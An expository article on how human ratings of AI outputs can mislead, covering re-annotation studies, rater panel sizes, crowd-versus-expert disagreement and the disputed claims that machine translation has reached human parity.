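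Written reasons have limits as well. When Lin and colleagues added their nine experts' stated scoring criteria to the information used to adapt the model to each expert, the model matched the actual scores less closely for seven of them. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalizations, and the technique may handle long descriptions badly. Even so, a rater who cannot explain a verdict well may be right.

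Testing the effect of expertise requires at least two experts who work separately. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labeled the kinds of evaluation expressed in TED talks, with "Ambiguous" and "Uncertain" as separate options. Their agreement stayed low after a semester of training. The gold labels came from one senior researcher, so the study cannot show whether trained linguists would have agreed with one another.

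### Google's re-annotation of translations

Researchers at Google tried a second look in translation, where claims that machines match professionals rest on human ratings. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme in which professional translators mark each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. The marks add up to a score.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, used news texts from a 2023 translation competition. Fifteen systems and one human translator had translated 247 passages from Chinese into English, and 12 systems and one human translator had translated 100 passages from English into German. Three professionals marked each document. One of them then reviewed their own marks and the other two reviewed each other's, deleting, changing or adding marks. They also reviewed marks made by automatic systems. They were not told whose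 marks they were reviewing.

The table gives the results for human marks, as percentages of the number of marks before review.

| | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Another's marks, Chinese–English | Another's marks, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81.3 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 67.3 |
| Changed | 7.8 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Deleted | 10.9 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| Added | 30.1 | 41.0 | 59.2 | 54.6 |

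The number of added marks relative to the number from the first pass is the second-pass yield. Suppose for simplicity that every mark is a genuine error. If the first pass finds a share $d_1$ of the errors and the second pass finds a share $d_2$ of those left, the yield is

$$Y = \frac{d_2(1-d_1)}{d_1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_1 = \frac{d_2}{d_2+Y}.$$

Even if the second pass found every remaining error ($d_2 = 1$), yields of 0.301 and 0.410 would mean that the first pass had found only 77 percent of the errors in the Chinese–English translations and 71 percent in the English–German ones. If the remaining errors were harder to see and the second pass found 30 percent of them ($d_2 = 0.3$), the first pass would have found only 50 and 42 percent.

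When raters review their own work, the yield mainly measures attention and time, because the new errors they mark are mostly ones they already knew how to recognize. Reviewing a colleague's marks brings in different knowledge but also different taste, and raters deleted about twice as many of a colleague's marks as of their own.

Both high and low yields can mislead. A reviewer who feels obliged to find something may add incorrect marks, which inflates the yield. A low yield may mean that the first pass was thorough, or that reviewers could not detect the remaining errors in either pass.

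Because Riley and colleagues had no gold labels to check the added marks against, they tested whether separate raters agreed more after review. They compared the rater who had reviewed their own marks with each of the two who had swapped. One measure was how often two sets of marks gave the same ranking of two translations (better, worse or tied). Against one of the swapping raters, this agreement rose from 52.6 to 56.6 percent for Chinese–English and from 57.2 to 65.9 percent for English–German. Results were similar against the other.

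They conclude that review improved the annotations. That is plausible, and copying cannot explain the rise in agreement because neither side had seen the other's marks. But agreement could also have risen because a second look led everyone toward the same bias, such as marking more trivial points of style. To show directly that accuracy had improved, someone would have to check independently whether the added marks were real errors. Even after review, raters disagreed on more than a third of the rankings, and the study cannot show how much of that disagreement came from ambiguity.

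The researchers also tested whether reviewers trusted existing marks too much. In one document per language pair, they inserted artificial "major" error marks, each covering one or two words, where none of the three original raters had marked anything. Reviewers left 12.8 percent of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8 percent in English–German. The median reviewer kept 8.8 and 13.5 percent, respectively, and one English–German reviewer kept 78.8 percent, so a few people account for much of the problem. This tests whether reviewers reject false alarms, which is a different skill from finding unmarked errors.

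### How many raters a real split requires

Small panels often fail to reveal a split among evaluators. If one evaluator in five would defend the minority verdict on an output, two randomly chosen raters will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Three will be unanimous 52 percent of the time, and ten 11 percent. When two raters disagree, it is impossible to tell from their verdicts alone whether opinion is evenly divided or one of them holds a rare view. In HealthBench, 94 percent of the cases had exactly two raters.

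Evaluations usually use three to five raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough, using simulations fitted to real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, among other things. One simulated model gave answers in the same proportions as people did, while the other's proportions were partly scrambled. They looked for the fewest ratings a statistical test needed to tell the two models apart reliably. On every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, but almost always with more than ten raters per item, and so fewer than 100 items. If a developer only wants to know how often a model matches the majority vote, however, many items with a few raters each work better, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*.

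Those simulations treated every rating as independent, but in practice one person rates many items and brings the same leanings to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who rated what. On a measure that compares the full spread of answers, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 (the most they tried) for chatbot safety, and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

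These figures are for distinguishing two models on largely subjective questions, and a team investigating a few disputed outputs may need fewer raters. A large panel also shows only how much raters disagree, not why, because a hundred people who all lack the expertise to judge the task will disagree too.

### What to do when agreement falls

A team whose agreement has just fallen could proceed as follows:

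1. Have the raters judge some older outputs again, mixed in with the new ones. If agreement has fallen on the old outputs too, look for a change in the raters or their working conditions. If it has held, the new outputs are different, though kappa can fall merely because faults have become rarer.
2. Take a random sample of the disputed outputs, supply any missing context, define any vague terms, and have fresh raters judge them.
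3. Return whatever is still in dispute to the original raters a few weeks later, with sources, more time and everyone's reasons without names. Ask them to tick every verdict they find defensible. Verdicts that raters withdraw were probably errors.
4. Where raters stand firm, ask at least two experts to judge separately. If the experts agree, the raters were probably out of their depth. If the experts split but accept each other's verdicts as defensible, record the split or write a rule that settles it. If each insists that the other is wrong, leave the case open, because the question may be beyond the experts as well.
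5. Send the experts a random sample of outputs on which the raters agreed, since errors that all the raters share produce no disagreement.

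## Crowd judgments against expert judgments

If crowd raters have reached their limit on a task, experts should begin to disagree with them. A developer can check for this by having both groups judge the same outputs. Expert raters have professional training in the task that crowd raters, who may be ordinary users or online workers paid by the item, lack. The comparison needs no gold labels. It only requires that the experts see some faults the crowd can't, even if they are sometimes wrong.

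### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the approval gap $G$, the share of outputs that the crowd approves minus the share that experts approve. If $\pi$ is the share of faulty outputs, $a_C$ and $a_E$ are the false approval rates of the crowd and the experts, and $f_C$ and $f_E$ are their false alarm rates, then

$$G = \pi(a_C - a_E) - (1-\pi)(f_C - f_E).$$

The crowd raters in the earlier example, who could not tell an improved model from one with hidden faults, catch 80 percent of visible faults and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound outputs. We can compare them with hypothetical experts who catch 90 percent and wrongly flag 5 percent.

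| | Old model | Improved model | Faults hidden from the crowd | Faults hidden from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 40% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Crowd approves | 62.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Experts approve | 61.0% | 90.8% | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Approval gap (points) | +1.0 | −4.3 | +25.5 | −4.3 |

The crowd approves the same share of outputs from all three newer models. The experts' verdicts reveal the hidden faults only if the experts can detect them.

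The gap also shrinks as faults become rarer. If 5 percent of outputs are faulty and both groups have the same false alarm rate, the gap cannot exceed five percentage points, even if the experts catch every fault and the crowd catches none.

The average gap between crowd and expert judgments can hide disagreements, because opposite ones cancel out. If the crowd approves 100 outputs that experts reject and rejects another 100 that experts approve, the gap is zero. Correlating the two groups' scores output by output reveals these disagreements. So does counting reversals, where the groups prefer opposite answers in a comparison or rank two models in opposite orders.

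Crowd workers and experts can often disagree on individual comparisons and still rank models in the same order. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Counting ties, their verdicts differed on 23.6 percent. Ranking the six models by either group's votes gave the same order.

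The ranking stayed stable largely because most models' win rates were far enough apart. Switching from experts to crowd moved each model's win rate by no more than 2.8 points, and only one pair of neighbours in the ranking was less than 2.5 points apart. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change at least one model's rank with probability 0.28 on a six-model leaderboard and 0.86 on a ten-model one. A reward model learns from individual votes, so it may not benefit at all from disagreements cancelling out, though Jha did not test that.

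### Why the groups might differ

When the gap between crowd and expert judgments widens from one model to the next, something in the new outputs has affected one group's judgments more than the other's. The cause could be faults that only experts can see. But the crowd may also care about readability while experts care about method. Experts may have had longer instructions, more time or a chance to compare notes, and the two groups may like different styles.

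Most of these differences would produce a roughly constant gap, so a change in the gap is more informative than its size. But the gap can also change because a new model brings out a difference in taste that earlier outputs didn't, for instance by writing longer answers. A developer can narrow down the cause by giving both groups the same instructions and mixing in older outputs to see whether the raters have changed. Experts can also name the fault behind each rejection and have the crowd look again. Raters who say they missed the fault had reached the limit of their ability to judge the output, while those who saw it and didn't mind were using a different criterion.

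### A crowd that agrees with itself

The most striking gap between crowd and expert judgments is in SummEval, a set of news summaries that Fabbri and colleagues published in 2021. Sixteen systems each summarized 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The systems predate current language models, so the summaries contain more surface errors than a model would make today. Two re-analyses in November 2026 still found something new in the data.

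Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, first measured how well each group agreed with itself. One crowd worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, depending on the criterion. For experts the range was 0.60 to 0.93. But the experts had an advantage because they scored in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second. In the first round, Fabbri and colleagues had measured an alpha of 0.41 among experts, slightly below the crowd's 0.49, so a developer choosing between the groups on independent agreement alone would have picked the crowd.

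Between the groups, the correlation was only 0.006 to 0.072. Random error cannot explain a figure that low. If two panels measure the same quality and their errors are independent, the correlation between their average scores should be about

$$\sqrt{R_C R_E},$$

where $R_C$ and $R_E$ are the reliabilities of the two averages, meaning the share of their variance that is not random error. For coherence, Narayanan estimates reliabilities of 0.83 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, which gives an expected correlation of 0.81. The actual correlation was 0.04. The crowd workers were responding to something they shared with one another and not with the experts.

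The article being summarized explained 11 to 16 percent of the variance in crowd scores, depending on the criterion, while the system that wrote the summary explained 0.6 to 1.2 percent. With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, chance alone would give about 15/1,599, or 0.9 percent, so the crowd's scores were useless for ranking the systems. In expert scores, the system explained 18 to 34 percent of the variance. Narayanan checked whether crowd workers had rewarded length and found that they hadn't. The cause of the divergence between crowd and expert scores remains unknown.

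Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared the median crowd score with the median expert score using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. The correlations between crowd and expert scores were all slightly above zero, so the negative alphas do not mean that the crowd preferred the summaries that experts disliked. Alpha also counts it as disagreement when two groups use different parts of the scale. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries, whereas the crowd's most common median score was 4 on every criterion.

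Haldar and colleagues also found that the crowd barely distinguished the four criteria. They calculated alpha for each pair of criteria, treating the two as raters, and it averaged 0.45 for the crowd, as though workers had entered one overall impression of a summary four times. The experts' scores moved together on two of the six pairs and slightly in opposite directions on the other four.

These results show that the crowd and the experts measured different things, but don't prove that the experts measured quality. The difference in procedure could also explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who had hired only the crowd would have had consistent ratings and no warning that the ratings didn't show which system was better.

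### Answers that look well supported

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained their own imitation models and had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' outputs blind with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, with three workers per comparison. The workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

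Targeted tests gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, the same model scored 15 after broad imitation training, and ChatGPT scored 31. Meanwhile, the share of outputs that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57 percent to 98 percent or more. One imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm in ChatGPT's usual layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

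Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or a lot of time could miss such errors. Some of the workers' approval was deserved, because imitation training made the models much better at following instructions. The study compares crowd ratings with benchmark scores rather than with expert judgments of the same outputs, so it shows a gap between approval and accuracy but not how many of the errors experts would have caught.

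People can also see that an answer cites sources without checking those sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,652 votes from a site of the same name, where users ask a question and choose between two answers from AI systems with web search. Users favoured answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their statistical model of the votes, supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273) were associated with similar increases in an answer's odds of winning.

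These figures are correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may be attractive for other reasons. An experiment by Li and Aral makes a causal explanation more plausible. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that, in this experiment, adding citations raised people's trust in an answer whether or not the citations were valid or relevant.

Researchers seem to treat citations differently. Voters on SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the text (*SciArena*, 2025). In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from 102 researchers on the site, adjusting for the length and content of the answers. When an answer's lead in citation count rose by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points.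 The same increase in the diversity of its sources raised the chance by 1.8 points.

The lay and expert raters judged different answers to different questions, so the difference in their ratings may not reflect a difference in how they judge. Scientific answers may contain more superfluous citations. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a small check by Miroyan and colleagues, in which three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena pairs. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the user 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent for random voting. Where they disagreed, it is hard to say who was wrong, because only the user knew what the question was meant to find out.

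### When experts disagree with experts

Experts also disagree with each other, so a gap between crowd and expert judgments doesn't by itself show that the crowd is wrong. In Jha's data, the two experts who judged each pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. In a second dataset Jha examined, the researchers who built a benchmark and a group of recruited experts had judged the same answers. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as the crowd and experts did in the first dataset (9.2 percent). The questions and models were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but their similarity suggests that a 9 percent reversal rate is weak evidence against a crowd.

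A second, independent group of experts is a useful baseline. If the crowd differs from the first group no more than the two expert groups differ from each other, the gap is little evidence of the crowd's limits.

Without a baseline, noise in expert ratings can obscure the result. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a package of ready-made procedures improved AI-written plans for finding lung cancer biomarkers. Two experts and four biomedical reviewers without specialist training scored 21 outputs on seven-point scales, with two non-expert ratings for each output. For one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised the non-experts' average score by 1.68 points but left the experts' average unchanged. A package that improved only the presentation would produce this pattern, and the researchers suggest this explanation.

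The evidence for it is very weak. The Kimi comparison uses one output without the package and two with it. The experts showed no detectable agreement about which outputs were better, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores) of −0.15. Their scores differed by an average of 0.67 points, more than the 0.39 points the package added to expert scores across all six models. The researchers also work for the company behind the package.

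Expertise helps more in some fields than in others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's view that expert intuition can be trusted only if the field has regularities a person can learn and the expert has practised for a long time with feedback. Programmers get quick feedback when their code fails, but long-range political forecasters wait years for it, and their record is poor. The paper, from the company Forum AI, reports agreement (alpha) of 0.69 to 0.83 between experts who applied written standards to AI news answers. Shared standards can produce agreement by themselves, so these figures don't show that the experts would have agreed without the standards, or that they were right.

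Some of the gap also comes from ambiguity, which affects both groups. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, three trained PhD students, classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 165 crowd coders do the same. The crowd agreed with the students less than recent language models did. But crowd coders also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided the students. A gap between crowd and experts is therefore better evidence of crowd error when several experts independently agree about an output than when they disagree.

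An AI judge can't settle which group is right. On the SummEval summaries, the largest judge Narayanan tested correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at most 0.07 with the crowd. In Jha's data, all three AI judges agreed slightly more often with the crowd. A study's own researchers aren't neutral either. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) had 468 crowd workers score 900 chatbot responses for how well they supported the user's agency. When the researchers inspected cases where the workers and an AI judge disagreed, they tended to side with the AI. They suggested the workers may have lacked knowledge or time, but they had also written the rubric the AI was applying. Where a question has a factual answer, checking it directly is better than getting another opinion.

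### When the gap closes

The gap between crowd and expert approval can close because the crowd has become better at the task, because the model has stopped making the errors that only experts noticed, or because the experts have stopped noticing them. If the crowd has learned to see the faults, its approval falls towards the experts'. If expert approval rises towards the crowd's, the model may have improved or the experts may no longer be able to see its errors. The approval rates in the table above are the same in both cases.

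A study of AI-written fiction shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI models and writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. In blind pairwise comparisons, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better-written passage. The AI models first worked from instructions and examples alone. The researchers then took 30 of the authors, fine-tuned ChatGPT on each one's complete works, and repeated the comparison.

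The study's results are odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the ratio is $(p/(1-p))^2$, so the ratios can be converted back to percentages.

| How often readers chose the AI passage for writing quality | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions and examples | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's works | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

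The gap between trained and general readers fell from about 30 points to 12, mainly because the trained readers' judgments moved towards those of the general readers. When the model was given only instructions and examples, trained readers liked a passage less the more confidently an AI detector classified it as machine-written. After fine-tuning, that link largely disappeared, and the detector flagged 3 percent of AI passages, down from 97 percent.

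One explanation is that fine-tuning removed clichés and other faults. Another is that it removed the signs that trained readers used to recognize machine writing and mark it down. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their analysis, features such as the density of clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between the detector score and trained readers' preferences before fine-tuning, which leaves most of that link unexplained. After fine-tuning, these features accounted for almost none of it.

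The trained readers do not seem to have been guessing, since their agreement on writing quality (kappa) rose from 0.41 to 0.67 after fine-tuning, while the general readers' went from 0.08 to 0.12. But SummEval's crowd showed that people can agree closely on something other than quality, and fiction has no correct answers to check the readers' ratings against.

For code, medicine or mathematics, a developer can supplement expert opinion by running the program, tracing the evidence or checking the proof. These checks should include outputs that both crowd workers and experts approved. Translation is a middle case because there is no single correct answer, but a professional can point to many errors. Using professional translators instead of crowd workers has changed which translation systems rank highest.

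## Machine translation and the claims of human parity

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two other groups had shown the same machine and human translations to different raters, who preferred the human ones. Researchers have disputed claims of this kind ever since. They usually publish their translations and ratings, so readers can see which features of an evaluation hid a difference in quality.

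Much of the data comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Each year its organizers release new texts, collect translations from competing systems and have people rate those translations. They also commission a professional translation, called the human reference, and often have raters score it as if it came from another system.

### Microsoft's claim

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. They used Chinese news from WMT's 2017 contest and paid for a new human translation because the official reference contained known errors.

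Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, without the rest of the article. They rated how accurately the English conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who missed them. Each translation in the table received at least 1,827 ratings. The standardized score is in standard deviations and corrects for how generous each rater was.

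| | Average score | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| Official human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The first two rows do not differ significantly, which is what the parity claim means. Under this definition, a worse evaluation makes parity easier to reach, because noisy ratings or a small sample can hide a real difference. The table pools three rounds of rating, and in two of them, each with about a third of the data, the corrected Google output also tied with the new human translation.

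The pooled sample was large enough, though, to distinguish the corrected Google output from another Microsoft system that scored only 0.07 standard deviations higher. If the crowd workers had seen a sizeable difference between the human translation and Microsoft's best system, the test would have detected it.

The official human reference also tied with the previous year's best machine translation system. Taken literally, the definition implies that machines had already reached parity in 2017. Hassan and colleagues concluded instead that the reference was poor, and reported that crowd workers hired as translators often start from online machine translation. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it means that a parity result depends on which human translation the machine has to match.

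### Documents, original texts and professionals

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared the new human translation with the output of Microsoft's best system. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience, showed them both versions and asked which was better. Four translators saw the Chinese original and judged meaning, while four others saw only the English and judged how well it read. All eight rated both isolated sentences and whole articles.

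| | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, isolated sentences (208 ratings) | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles (200 ratings) | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English only, isolated sentences (208 ratings) | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English only, whole articles (200 ratings) | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Professionals who judged the meaning of isolated sentences showed no significant preference (first row), so they did no better than Microsoft's crowd at telling the translations apart. On whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. The samples are small, and each sentence row includes only two translators because the researchers discarded the sentence ratings of two others who had seen overlapping text. But the researchers saw the same tendency within individual raters.

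Raters could see some errors only by reading the whole article. In an article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence cannot tell that the names are inconsistent.

Raters who saw only the English preferred the human translation even when they judged isolated sentences. Läubli and colleagues suggest that the raters who judged meaning, most of them native speakers of Chinese, were more tolerant of English that followed the Chinese closely.

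Half of the Chinese sentences in the 2017 test had started as English news, which WMT's translators had put into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that vocabulary was 13 percent more varied in the sentences originally written in Chinese than in the translated ones.

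Toral and colleagues had five people rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences. The rankers saw the sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring source sentences visible. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On texts originally written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

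They then reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings. The human translation scored about five points out of 100 higher on sentences of Chinese origin, but no higher on the others. The five-point lead narrowly missed significance in an analysis of all the sentences (p = 0.06), but was significant for the Chinese-origin sentences alone. The crowd had therefore recorded at least a small difference, which the back-translated half of the test had hidden.

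Simplicity may be only part of the explanation. WMT's Chinese versions contained grammatical errors and mistranslated names, so the people who translated them back into English worked from flawed text.

The five raters were two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers. On texts of Chinese origin, the human translation led by 1.05 points among the professionals but by only 0.38 among the researchers, a lead that was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more (kappa 0.254, against 0.130 for the researchers). Both groups ranked the same outputs, so the difference in kappa cannot come from a change in how common faults were, unlike in the earlier example of an improving model.

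These figures are for the 18 documents that all five raters completed. Over all 49 documents, the figures were closer together, at 0.265 and 0.196. There was only one pair of professionals, so the difference could also be due to those two people in particular.

### Does a bigger gap mean a better evaluation?

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk openly assumed that professional human translation was still superior and that evaluations differed in how well they detected this. It is circular to choose an evaluation because it favours humans and then cite its result as proof that humans are better. Pointing to specific errors avoids this problem, because another reader can check them.

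Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, brought the two groups together and counted errors. A bilingual member of the team examined 150 sentences in context, without knowing who or what had translated them, and found at least one error in 81 sentences of the human translation and 118 of the machine translation. These counts are one person's judgment, but they fit the translators' preferences.

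The researchers ordered a second human translation from a different agency, which had a native speaker check the English. That version had errors in 103 of the 150 sentences. It left out some meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 22 for the first human translation and 34 for the machine, apparently because the editing removed content to make the English smoother. When professionals judged whole articles for meaning, 50 percent of ratings favoured the second translation and 41 percent the machine, which is not a significant difference. When they judged the English alone, 61 percent favoured the human version and 18 percent the machine.

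Professionals who judged whole articles rated the same system below one human translation on meaning and level with another. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues recommended using professional raters, whole documents and original source texts. They also recommended judging the English separately from the meaning and using reference translations that editors had not heavily polished.

### The contests of 2018 to 2020

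WMT had a similar result in 2018, when an English–Czech system scored significantly higher than the human reference. The organizers warned against calling this parity. In 2019 they used only texts originally written in the source language and gave raters more context. The human Czech translation then scored higher than every system, including the 2018 winner. According to Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, its lead over that winner was 0.11 to 0.22 standard deviations when raters saw isolated passages, 0.24 when they could see the surrounding document, and 0.39 when they rated whole documents.

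For other language pairs, the 2019 contest still produced results that its organizers described as parity or "super-human". *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reported that crowd workers had supplied about two thirds of the judgments and machine translation researchers the rest. Only about half of the crowd's judgments came from workers who had passed quality control. After a new evaluation that included professional translators, the paper rejected every claim except that of parity for English–German.

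For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) then collected several kinds of ratings for translations from the 2020 contest. They used ten English–German and ten Chinese–English translations, five of them by people. Crowd workers first scored each passage from 0 to 6 with the whole document in view, and professional translators then used the same scale. A separate group of professionals marked every error under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme, in which a major error usually counts for five points and a minor one for one.

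The table shows where the five human translations ranked among the ten.

| Human translation | Original contest | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, reworded | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, first | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, second | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

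When professionals replaced the crowd, using the same scale and context, every human translation rose above every machine translation. The professionals rated each passage three times and the crowd once, but each translation's average covers more than 1,400 passages, so the extra ratings are unlikely to explain the change.

Linguists produced the reworded German translation by paraphrasing an existing one as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. The second Chinese–English translation was also at a disadvantage in the original contest because the crowd workers did not see the Chinese and compared each entry with a different human translation. They may have marked down correct wording that differed from that translation.

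When professionals marked errors instead of rating translations on a 0–6 scale, the human translations stayed in the same order, but their lead over the machines was clearer. On the scale, the second human Chinese–English translation scored 4.29 and the best machine translation 4.03. When the professionals marked errors, the human translation lost 3.62 points per passage and the machine translation lost 5.03.

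Using professional raters, whole documents or original source texts each helped evaluators find a difference between human and machine translation that an earlier evaluation had missed. But expertise or context alone was not always enough. In 2018, professionals who judged the meaning of isolated Chinese–English sentences saw no difference, and Google's crowd workers, who could see the whole document, still ranked one of the Chinese–English human translations seventh.

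### The reference loses its lead

Expert error marking ranked human translations first in 2020, but by 2024 it ranked machine translations first. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT's expert campaigns from 2022 to 2024. In the first two years, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese–English in 2023, where it came 12th of 16. In 2024, it ranked first in none of the three pairs. It came second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references came sixth and ninth of 19.

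Across the three years, experts marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the reference's segments, depending on the language pair. These percentages are a poor guide to how the reference ranked against the machines. For English–Chinese in 2022, experts marked errors in 86 percent of segments but still ranked the reference first. The 2024 English–Spanish reference had the lowest percentage, 19, but ranked eighth. The percentage also depends on how strict the raters are and how many mark each segment, so it cannot show whether references got worse over time.

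The 2025 contest used a new set of texts, chosen partly because they were hard to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human reference was in the winning group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the winning group for 14 of the 16 pairs in the contest. The source texts were originals and the raters saw whole documents, as the critics of 2018 had asked. For most pairs, raters marked errors and then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100.

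The decline isn't uniform, however. For two language pairs, professionals used the same detailed error scheme as in the 2024 campaigns. The Japanese–Chinese reference rose from second place in 2024 to sole first place. The English–Korean reference had the best score but was statistically tied with two machine translation systems.

The raters also differed from one language pair to another, and the results differ with them.

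| Raters in 2025 | Language pairs with a reference | Reference in the winning group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators, with some linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Paid online pool of bilingual speakers | 6 | 1 |
| University linguists, researchers and students | 3 | 0 |

This pattern fits the earlier finding that professionals value human translation more than other raters do, but it doesn't prove that the raters' expertise caused the difference. Nobody assigned raters to languages at random. The professionals judged Estonian and Icelandic, which have less text for training translation systems, and different agencies wrote the references. English–Chinese is a clear exception to the pattern, since raters described as professional translators or linguists placed the reference 11th, with 82.1 points to the winner's 88.4.

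### Better machines, poor references or missed errors

The simplest explanation for the change is that machines now translate better. The objections to Microsoft's claim do not apply to the expert campaigns of 2024, in which professionals marked specific errors. A small recheck of the 2025 results supports this explanation for one language. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation re-marked 40 English–Serbian documents in nine versions. The human translation had ranked behind five machines in the official results, but in the recheck it looked about as good as two of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had fewer errors and a higher score than the human translation.

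Poor references are another possible explanation, and sometimes the likelier one. Kocmi and colleagues note that professional agencies wrote the 2025 references but may not have revised them as thoroughly as they would a published book or a sworn translation. The English–Russian reference was in the third group, and two AI judges also gave it the lowest average score of the 13 references they rated. A machine that beats such a translation may be good enough for some customers, but it has not necessarily matched the best a translator can do.

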